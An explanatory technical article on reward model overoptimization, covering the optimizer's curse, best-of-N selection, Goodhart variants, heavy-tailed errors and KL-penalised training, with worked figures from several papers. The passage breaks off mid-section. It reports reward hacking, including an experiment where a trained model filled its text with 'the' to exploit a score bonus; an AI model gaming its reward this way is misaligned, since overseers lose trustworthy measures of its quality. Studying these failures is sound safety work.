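# Detecting whether a proxy's errors concentrate among its highest-scored outputs

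## What does it mean for errors to concentrate at the top?

A proxy is an easily obtained score used in place of a quantity that is hard to measure. A university admits students on exam results because it cannot know in advance how well they will do in their degrees. A drug company ranks molecules by a computed binding strength because every laboratory assay takes time and money. Developers of AI chatbots score a model's responses with a reward model, which they usually train on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The quantity that the proxy stands in for is the true value, and a label is one measurement of it by a person, an exact check or a laboratory test. The proxy's error on an output is its score minus the true value, with both on a common scale, so a positive error means that the proxy overrates the output.

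Developers usually judge a proxy by its accuracy over a broad sample of outputs, but then use it to select only the highest-scored ones. Its scores can therefore be accurate for nearly all outputs and still be wrong for the few that developers select.

In best-of-N selection, a chatbot drafts N answers to each question, scores them with a reward model and shows the user only the top scorer. The true value of an answer is the grade an expert would give after checking it properly, which might take an hour, while the reward model takes a fraction of a second. Suppose the reward model overrates long, confident-sounding answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of an online textbook on training chatbots from human feedback, lists such answers among the usual ways of gaming a reward model. This error does no harm when N = 1, because there is nothing to select, but when N = 100 the user may well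 get the most verbose of the hundred answers.

### Some overstatement is unavoidable

Even a reward model with no such weakness overrates the answers it scores highest. Suppose the true value V of the chatbot's answers follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the error X follows the same distribution independently of V, and the score is S = V + X. This reward model is unbiased in the sense that its average error is zero, both over all answers and over answers of any given true value. But since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of a given score on average, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5.

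When the two spreads differ, the split follows the variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal V and X:

E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor, the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the error variance is a quarter of the true variance, the factor is 0.8, and an answer scoring 3 has a true quality of 2.4 on average. A better reward model brings the factor closer to 1, but any noise leaves some shrinkage.

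Under best-of-N selection, the gap widens as N grows. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, and the score's standard deviation is √2, so the best of 100 answers scores about 3.55 on average. Half of that reflects true quality, so the answer's true quality averages about 1.77. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives a general expression for the overstatement, which is the average error of the selected outputs: (1 − shrinkage factor) × (standard deviation of the scores) × (expected maximum of N standard normals). In this example, the overstatement is 1.09 for N = 10, 1.77 for N = 100 and 2.29 for N = 1,000.

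Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Their 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error, put it at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart (the original paper reported 0.22) and at 0.07 when they lie three apart.

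*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves are not bad. In the normal example, the highest-scored answer is still the best bet among the hundred, but it would be a mistake to promise the user 3.55.

The curse is also roughly as large as predicted in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. That score was the proxy, and 600 held-out items supplied the labels. After many rounds on the same test items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. For rewrites accepted in the first round, before any items were reused, a model of pure selection noise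 predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64. The observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. Individual tasks differed more from the predictions. In one, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though this was based on only a handful of accepted rewrites.

### Overstatement, plateau and reversal

A gap between score and true value is compatible with three different situations. In the normal example, raising the score from 3 to 5 raises the expected true value from 1.5 to 2.5. The overstatement grows, but picking the higher-scored output is still the right choice. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions, the true value must keep rising with the proxy, no matter how high the proxy goes.

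In a plateau, the true value stops rising as the score increases. An answer scoring 5 has a true value of 1.5, the same as an answer scoring 3, so drawing more answers wastes computing power but doesn't make the chosen one worse. A plateau is harmless if, for example, the true value is whether a sum is correct and every top-scored answer is correct, because no better answer exists. It is a bad sign only if the true value levels off below that of the chatbot's better answers.

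A reversal is a fall in true value as the score rises further. For example, the answer scoring 5 might be worth 0.5. Overoptimization means optimising a proxy past the point where the true value begins to fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

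Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true value can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They prove that for best-of-N and some related methods the true value changes direction at most once. When it rises and then falls, the best N to use is at the turning point, which they call the hacking threshold.

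The size of the overstatement alone does not distinguish these cases. It is 1.5 at a score of 3 in all three cases, and at a score of 5 it grows to 2.5 under ordinary noise, 3.5 on the plateau and 4.5 in the reversal. Someone who sees only that the scores exceed the labels cannot tell whether to draw more answers or fewer.

### The baseline, and which error to measure

Every imperfect proxy of the kind in the normal example overrates its top-scored outputs, so a useful test must check whether they are more overrated than ordinary shrinkage predicts. Suppose experts label a batch of best-of-100 winners in the running case, which score 3.55 on average. If the winners turn out to be worth 1.8, noise alone explains the gap. If they turn out to be worth 0.9, the proxy overstates their value by 2.65. Noise accounts for 1.77 of that, and the remaining 0.88 is evidence that errors concentrate at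 the top. Evidence of a reversal would also require the experts to label winners from a weaker selection, such as best-of-10, and find them worth more than 0.9.

The baseline depends on the variances of V and X, which have to be estimated from labels on ordinary answers, and the normal formula is only an approximation. Hu and Tang checked it by measuring how much of a winning rewrite's lead over its rivals survived on held-out items. The normal formula's estimate of the surviving share was off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 for a version that used the actual distribution of effects. The normal formula overestimated the surviving share where extreme effects were more common than a normal distribution predicts, which is also where a test for errors at the top is most needed.

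The baseline also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in the normal example removes the expected overstatement. An answer that used to score 3 now scores 1.5 and is worth 1.5 on average, and the same holds at every other score. The Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend has the same effect. For a proxy already adjusted this way, the right baseline is zero, and any overstatement at the top counts as excess.

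A model can be well calibrated on average without being well calibrated on its highest-scored outputs, and people often mistake the first property for the second. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from a decade of *Management Science* that evaluated decision rules with models fitted to data, and found that all but two used a method prone to the curse. A common defence was that the fitted models were accurate, stable and well calibrated. This defence fails because picking the option the model rates best selects a different set of cases from those on which the modeller checked it.

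The kind of error a test measures also matters. The average absolute error describes how far off the proxy is on a typical output. The average signed error at the top measures how much the proxy overstates the value of its highest-scored outputs, which matters to anyone who will report the score, budget on it or compare it with a safety threshold. Ranking error at the top matters to anyone who only wants the best answer. A proxy can have a large error of one kind and none of another. A reward model that adds 5 to every true value has an average error and an overstatement of 5, but it picks the best answer every time. Another might overrate half of its top-scored answers and underrate the other half by the same amount. Its average signed error at the top would be zero, but it could still regularly rank a mediocre answer above an excellent one.

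*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment in randomized experiments, also distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true mean from regret, the amount by which the truly best option beats the chosen one. Regret depends only on which option wins, not on its estimate. Smith and Winkler's three equal options show how much the two can differ. The expected disappointment is at its largest, 0.85, but the regret is zero because no better option was available.

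### The calibration curve

Overstatement requires scores and true values on one scale. The question of whether picking higher scores helps does not, and a single curve answers it. Rank the chatbot's possible answers to a question by score and give each its quantile u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true value of the answers at quantile u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, building on the set-up of Khalaf and colleagues, use it to write down the expected true value V(N) of the answer that best-of-N selection returns:

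V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

If N answers are drawn independently and no two scores tie, each answer's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An answer at quantile u has the highest score only if the other N − 1 answers all fall below u, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Averaged over u, each answer's expected contribution to the result is therefore the integral of Q(u) u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. This contribution is the same for all N answers, so the total is N times that integral.

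V(N) depends on the scores only through their order. The highest-scored output is chosen however small its lead, so squaring positive scores, taking their logarithm or stretching the top of the scale changes neither the choice nor V(N). This is why halving the scores earlier removed the overstatement without changing the choice. A reward model's users can therefore test for a reversal without first deciding what a score of 3 means.

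As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. At N = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of the chatbot's answers 63% of the time. Suppose that quality rises steadily with rank from 0 to 1, so that Q(u) = u, except that the top 2% of answers have a true value of 0. This exception lowers the average true value over all answers only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. Under best-of-N selection, however, V(N) rises to 0.74 at N = 7 and then falls to 0.13 at N = 100, where it would have been 0.99 without the exception.

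Gui and colleagues also work out what one more draw is worth:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Adding an answer to the first N changes the result only if the new answer scores higher than all of them. For any quantile u, the chance that the first N answers all score below u and the new one scores above it is u^N (1 − u). V(N + 1) − V(N) is the sum of the changes in Q across all u, each weighted by this chance. Since the weights are never negative, V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. As N grows without limit, V(N) approaches the value of Q at u = 1.

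A simpler summary of the curve is the tail excess, the average true value of the top-scored fraction minus the average over all outputs. A negative tail excess means that the top-scored answers are worse on average than answers picked at random. A positive one does not rule out a reversal, because Q can rise well above the average and then lose part of the gain. Gui and colleagues measured the tail excess on 500 competition mathematics problems with 256 answers to each. When the Tulu reward model saw both question and answer, the tail excess of the top 1% was +0.054 (in the proportion of correct answers). When it saw only the answer, the tail excess was −0.031, and the accuracy of best-of-N selection peaked at N = 4 and fell by six percentage points by N = 256. In a separate public data set, six of 65 combinations of task and reward model had a negative tail excess in the top eighth of scores,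 all of them in code generation. This suggests that top-scored answers are rarely worse than average, but the public data had only 32 answers per question, so it does not show whether this holds for larger N.

The same weight N u^(N−1) also gives the KL divergence, the usual measure of how strongly a method optimises. KL divergence measures how far an optimised model's output distribution has moved from the original one. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and average this over the optimised model's outputs. Substituting N u^(N−1) for that ratio and integrating gives log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that this is an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be smaller when the model often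 produces the same answer twice. Researchers use KL divergence to plot different amounts of optimisation on one axis, but it compares methods badly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which retrains the chatbot to earn high scores, produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N selection does for a similar gain.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds. The regressional kind is the shrinkage described above: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. They say it cannot be avoided, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian adjustment corrects for it. In the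 extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when longer answers are better up to a page and worse after that. The causal kind comes from acting on something that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In the adversarial kind, an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under heavy optimisation in their experiments, which normal regressional error cannot produce, and they attribute most of the fall to the extremal kind.

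## When does picking higher scores make results worse?

An answer can get an extremely high score because it is excellent, because the proxy badly overrates it, or both. Picking higher scores keeps helping as long as excellence remains a likely explanation for the highest ones. That depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and on whether bad answers have larger errors than good ones.

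### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about picking at random among outputs that score above a threshold t. As in the normal example, the score is S = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. X is independent of V, so good and bad answers are equally likely to have an error of any given size.

Suppose that large errors become rare so quickly that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. With a standard deviation of 1, errors above 3 are 17 times rarer than errors above 2, and errors above 4 are 43 times rarer than errors above 3. For any V with a finite average and no upper limit, the theorem then says that

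E[V | S ≥ t] → ∞ as t → ∞

so a high enough threshold selects answers of any quality one likes.

Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values far more often. P(X > t) eventually exceeds every exponential curve e^(−ct), however small c is. The second theorem assumes errors of this kind, plus a regularity condition that the common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy. It also assumes that P(V > t) shrinks faster than P(X > t) by more than a factor of t. In that case

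E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

and the answers above an extreme threshold are no better than answers picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The difference depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An answer that scores 10 might be average (V = 0) with an error of 10, or very good (V = 5) with an error of 5. If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, the second case is about 70 billion times as likely, because two deviations of 5 are far more probable than a single deviation of 10. If the errors instead follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre, an error of 10 is only about 14 times rarer than an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is as rare as before. The average answer with the larger error is then about 20,000 times as likely as the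 very good one. Answers scoring 10 then have an average true value of about 0.4, and answers scoring 100 only about 0.04.

The theorem requires V to have a lighter tail than the error. If true values are also heavy-tailed, as the profits of trading strategies are, an extreme score may well reflect a high true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that, in this case, the proxy's usefulness depends on the relative shapes of the two tails.

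Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N selection for N up to 65,536, mostly with true values spread twice as widely as the errors. The selected output's true value kept rising with N when errors were normal, but it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried with log-normal or Student-t errors. Five of the peaks came at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 and the other near 100,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never helped noticeably.

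If errors are independent of quality, a better answer always has a better chance of passing a threshold or winning a best-of-N contest, so the selected answers cannot be worse on average than randomly picked ones. The online post *when is goodhart catastrophic* gives this as the reason the theorems do not cover outcomes far worse than the starting point. Heavy-tailed independent errors can still undo all the gains from selection.

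### Training with a KL penalty

Developers who retrain a chatbot to earn high scores usually penalise it for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises E[S] − β · KL, where S is the score, KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a chatbot that stays close to the original will keep producing the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

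Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope can fail if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target average score and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some retrained model reaches that score within that divergence. Their construction moves a little probability onto answers with extremely high scores. Suppose scores follow the same Student-t distribution, and the retrained model draws one answer in a thousand from those scoring above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. If it instead draws one answer in a million from those scoring above a million, the average rises just as much, but the divergence falls to about 0.00003. If the scores were normal with the same variance, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 0.375. Because the retrained model is almost identical to the original, the average true value of its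 answers hardly changes, provided that true values are light-tailed.

The penalty works better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(S/β), which is exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because of independence, the second factor has the same average effect at every level of quality. Good answers therefore gain probability in proportion to exp(V/β), and weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if V has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues state this for light-tailed errors in general, but it holds only if exp(X/β) has a finite average. Normal errors meet this condition for every β. Laplace errors, whose density falls by a constant factor with each extra unit of error, fail it when β is no larger than their average absolute size.

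The heavy-tailed result shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice both the score and the divergence would usually grow, and that true value might grow with them. In one experiment, they deliberately produced the failure by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to the score used to train a small language model. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later, the score passed a billion and the text filled up with the word.

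Best-of-N selection cannot single out one absurd answer in this way, because it only chooses among the N answers it draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the winning score for moderately heavy tails. If the chance of a score above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), the average winning score grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2 that is (log N)², which is slow growth for a heavy-tailed score. But the bound applies only to the score, and the true value can still fall back to the starting average under errors of this kind.

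### Three regimes when quality has a ceiling

Many true values have an upper limit. For example, an answer can't be better than fully correct. Gui and colleagues found that when errors are independent, stronger selection for high scores can make the average true value of the selected outputs approach this limit, level off below it, or return to the overall average.

Suppose that half of the chatbot's answers are correct (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). To score s, a correct answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong answer needs an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer scoring s is correct are

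(share correct / share wrong) · p(s − 1) / p(s)

where p is the density of the errors. Everything depends on how much rarer the last unit of error is. The table gives the resulting probability that an answer is correct, for standard normal errors, Laplace errors with an average absolute size of 1, and Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
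|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Under normal errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by a larger factor than the one before, so an answer with a high enough score is almost certainly correct. Under Laplace errors, each extra unit is always e ≈ 2.7 times rarer, so a score of 100 is no better evidence of correctness than a score of 1. Under Student-t errors, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

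Gui and colleagues generalise this with the slope λ(t) = −d/dt log p(t), the rate at which the log density of the errors falls. If λ(t) approaches a limit λ* as t grows, the expected true value at the top of the ranking approaches

E[V e^(λ*V)] / E[e^(λ*V)]

For normal errors, the slope grows without limit and the formula gives the highest possible true value. For Student-t errors, λ* is 0 and the formula gives the plain average of the true values. For Laplace errors, λ* is one over their average absolute size, which gives a plateau between the two. This plateau can be high. For example, if the Laplace errors were a fifth as large as those in the table, 99.3% of the top-scored answers would be correct.

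When errors are independent and λ(t) never decreases, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of true values. Normal and Laplace errors both meet this condition. If independent errors have a λ(t) that decreases anywhere, there is a task with only two levels of quality in which the curve falls over some range of scores.

The regime describes what eventually happens as N grows, which may appear only at values of N far larger than those in use. In the right-or-wrong example, Gui and colleagues calculated that accuracy peaks at N = 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, at N = 11 with three and at N = 22 to 24 with five, since more degrees of freedom mean lighter tails. They also simulated 20,000 sets of 512 outputs for each of many combinations of error type and proxy quality, with true values spread evenly over a bounded range. Normal and Laplace errors never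 produced a clear fall in true value, while Student-t errors with up to six degrees of freedom always did. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

A better proxy delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from N = 12 to N = 32. A small share of heavy-tailed errors among otherwise normal ones also eventually brings the true value back to the average, and the fall begins later when that share is smaller.

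### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results for light-tailed errors all assume that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true value fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

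Some kinds of dependence between the true value V and the error X are harmless. If V and X are jointly normal, each extra point of score S changes the expected true value by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(S). This is negative only if higher scores go with lower quality across the whole range, which any broad test of accuracy would reveal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also finds a dependent case in which the true value grows without limit, by a factor that depends on the covariance, even though the correlation between score and true value among the selected outputs shrinks to zero. The paper counts this as a benign form of Goodhart's law because selection still raises the true value.

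Dependence does more damage when it affects the spread of the errors. Suppose good answers (V = 1) and bad answers (V = −1) are equally common, and both have normal errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 1.5 for bad ones. The odds are about 7 to 1 that an answer scoring 3 is good. At a score of 10, the odds are about 500,000 to 1 that the answer is bad, because a good answer would need an error of 9 standard deviations to score that high, while a bad one would need only 7.3.

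Gui and colleagues proved the general version for normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that depends on the true value v. As N grows, best-of-N selection converges to the true value at which σ(v) is largest. In the log-likelihood of an extreme score s, the spread enters through the term −s²/(2σ(v)²), while the true value enters only through a term proportional to s, so the squared term dominates at high enough scores. If the noisiest outputs are worse than average, selection eventually does worse than choosing at random, which cannot happen when errors are independent of the true value.

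In their simulation of this case, the proxy's errors were about seven times as widely spread for the worst outputs as for the best. True values ran from −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of 0. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and true value, the true value of the selected output peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 1.94 at N = 512. The peak could be no higher than 1.73, so the drop took it below 0, which is worse than picking at random. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but the true value still fell by 0.6 from its peak at N = 32. With correlations of 0.9 and above, no clear fall appeared by N = 512. When the best outputs had the widest errors instead, the true value kept rising.

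Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a proxy is unsafe even though its errors are unbiased and light-tailed. The true value V is standard normal. Answers with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean zero and variance 4, and all other answers have no error. An extreme score then almost always belongs to an answer in the noisy band, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9 inside the band. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value tends to 0 as the score grows, but direct calculation gives 1, the top of the band, because the errors inside the band have a constant spread and higher scores there still favour better answers. With either limit, the expected true value stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of the true value.

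The expected value drops on the way to that limit. Answers scoring 2 are worth about 0.9 on average, because many of them are free of error. Answers scoring 4 are worth about 0.3. The expected value then climbs again, reaching 0.96 at a score of 100.

### Correct answers against incorrect ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models selection as a competition between correct and incorrect answers, for tasks in which every answer is one or the other. If a share p of the chatbot's answers is correct, N draws contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N selection succeeds when the highest-scored correct answer scores above the highest-scored incorrect one.

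In the main example, the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. Going from one draw to two changes the outcome only if one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Accuracy therefore improves at first if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which for normal scores means μc > μw. When the number of draws N is large, accuracy depends on the standard deviations instead. The highest of m normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log m) standard deviations, so the top score of the group with the larger standard deviation grows faster and eventually exceeds the other group's, whatever the means. Accuracy can thus rise or fall at first, and rise or fall for large N, which gives four phases.

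| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 1 |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Typically falls, then rises towards 1 |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Typically rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0 |

If the spreads are equal, the highest-scored answer will, in the long run, come from the group with the higher mean. The reversal occurs in the third row, where correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. Yano and colleagues found that pattern in most of the real reward-model scores they examined.

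To estimate where the reversal sets in, they set the two approximate maxima equal:

μc + σc √(2 log n) = μw + σw √(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the crossover scale

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2 (σw − σc)²) )

The exponential makes n* extremely sensitive to the gap between the spreads. With a mean gap of 1, a spread gap of 0.5 gives an n* of about 7, a gap of 0.3 gives about 260, and a gap of 0.2 gives about 270,000. One reward model can therefore fail after a few draws while another with similar average accuracy is safe at any practical N.

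The formula gives the approximate N at which the two top scores cross, not the exact best N. It leaves out p, and √(2 log m) overestimates the average maximum for small samples, giving 3.03 for 100 draws when the true value is 2.51. In Yano and colleagues' synthetic tests, n* still came close to the best N. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then n* is about 7, while direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at N = 5, rising from 50% for a single draw to 65%. Accuracy falls below 50% at about N = 64, and reaches 45% at N = 100 and 21% at N = 1,000.

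Even when picking the highest score from more answers makes a correct pick more likely, an imperfect proxy reduces failures more slowly than a perfect checker. A perfect checker fails only if all N answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N and so becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. If scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation 1.5 times as large for correct answers as for incorrect ones, the proxy's failure rate falls only at about the rate N^(−1.25).

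Heavy-tailed scores alone don't show that picking higher scores will make results worse. If the correct answers' scores have the heavier tail, accuracy keeps improving. Taking the logarithm of positive scores can also turn a heavy tail into a light one without changing which answer scores highest. That change does matter when training with a KL penalty, because the training uses the size of the scores.

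### Which assumptions labels can check

The means and spreads in Yano and colleagues' model are easy to estimate by labeling a random sample of ordinary answers and comparing the scores of the correct and incorrect ones. With 100 labels per group, a spread gap of 0.5 would show up clearly. A useful estimate of n* is harder to get. If the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, the estimated spread gap has a standard error of about 0.11 with 100 labels per group, so estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 would both be unsurprising. With a mean gap of 1, a spread gap of 0.3 gives an n* of about 260, while 0.1 gives one above 10²¹. Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that estimates the same quantities without labels.

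A labelled sample can disprove that errors are independent of true value, but it can't prove it. In a right-or-wrong task with S = V + X, if the errors are independent, the scores of correct answers have the same distribution as those of incorrect answers, only shifted upwards. A difference in spread or shape disproves independence. A matching shape supports it only over the range of scores in the sample, and an ordinary sample contains very few of the answers that would be selected when N is large. Independence is harder to test when true values are graded, because the errors can only be computed once scores and labels are on the same scale.

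A finite sample likewise can't show how the tail of the errors behaves beyond the sampled range, which is where the limit theorems apply. Within that range, a plot can reveal a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above each level. The curve bends down more and more steeply for normal errors, becomes a straight line for Laplace errors and flattens out for heavy-tailed ones.

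For right-or-wrong tasks, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct equal the overall odds times the ratio of the score's density among correct answers to its density among incorrect ones. This holds without any assumption about the errors. We can estimate the ratio directly by labelling the top-scored answers, and Gui and colleagues built their labelled audit on the same idea.

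## Why can a proxy with good average accuracy fail at the top?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are worthless but score above all the others, and the reward model ranks the remaining answers correctly. About 2% of random pairs include a worthless answer, so the model is about 98% accurate. Best-of-N selection returns a worthless answer whenever one is among the N draws, which happens 47% of the time at N = 64.

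### How a small defect stays hidden

Gui and colleagues give a general bound on how much such a defect can matter. Take two proxies whose calibration curves agree except in the top fraction d of scores, and let true values range from r_min to r_max. The expected true values of their winners, V(N) and V′(N), then satisfy

|V(N) − V′(N)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − d)^N) ≤ (r_max − r_min) · Nd

The probability that all N answers fall below the top fraction d is (1 − d)^N, and the winner's expected value is then the same for both proxies. Otherwise the winner comes from the top region, where the curves differ by at most the range of true values. The first inequality becomes an equality if one curve is at the maximum throughout the top region and the other is at the minimum. The table gives the probability that the winner comes from the top fraction d.

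| Top fraction d | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 63% |

A defect in the top fraction d therefore has little visible effect until N approaches 1/d, but a smaller N is not always safe. In the earlier example where the top 2% of answers had no value, 1/d is 50, but the best N was 7. After seven draws, another adds so little quality that even a small added risk of selecting an answer from the top 2% outweighs the gain.

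Gui and colleagues prove the same bound for rare scoring errors of any kind. If one answer in 10,000 gets a wildly wrong score, these errors can affect best-of-64 selection only when such an answer is among the 64. That happens 0.6% of the time, so good results at N = 64 are almost no evidence about errors this rare.

### Reinforcement learning weights the top exponentially

Training with a KL penalty of strength β similarly favours high scores, because the optimal retrained model weights each answer by exp(S/β). *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows which scoring errors matter most under this weighting.

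They put true values on a quantile scale, so that the true value v of the original model's answers is uniform between 0 and 1. They also assume that the score is a function f(v) of the true value, and that this function only rearranges the levels of quality. Scores are then uniform too, and the KL divergence depends only on β. The average true value after training is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

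where f⁻¹(u) is the true value of answers that score u. Because true values are quantiles, this average is also a win rate, the chance that an answer from the retrained model beats one from the original. The factor e^(u/β) does the work that N u^(N−1) does in best-of-N selection. At β = 0.01, about 63% of the retrained model's answers come from the top 1% of scores, the same share as at N = 100.

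Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens when the proxy ranks the best or the worst c% of answers in reverse order and all others correctly. Their formula gives these win rates:

| β | KL divergence | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Best 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
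| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Under light optimisation, it hardly matters which half of the outputs the proxy misgrades. As the KL penalty weakens, errors in the worst half stop mattering, but errors in the best half make the win rate peak and then fall back towards 0.5, where it started. Zhang and colleagues also found that ranking just the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence, even if the proxy misgrades everything else. With the top 40% ranked correctly, even the worst case is near-optimal.

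Reversing the order of the best 10% loses at most 0.1, however, because the worst answer in that group still beats 90% of the original model's answers. Because the score is assumed to be a function of the true value, two equally good answers always get the same score. This rules out a reward model that overrates long answers, since it would give a long answer a higher score than an equally good short one. The theory is therefore about errors on the truly best answers, while the bound of Gui and colleagues is about errors on the highest-scored ones. Those errors can be much larger, because a bad answer with a top score can lose the whole range of true values, rather than just the difference between two excellent answers.

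Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks each answer against. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, then refined it by looking for features that distinguished two sample answers. The samples came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

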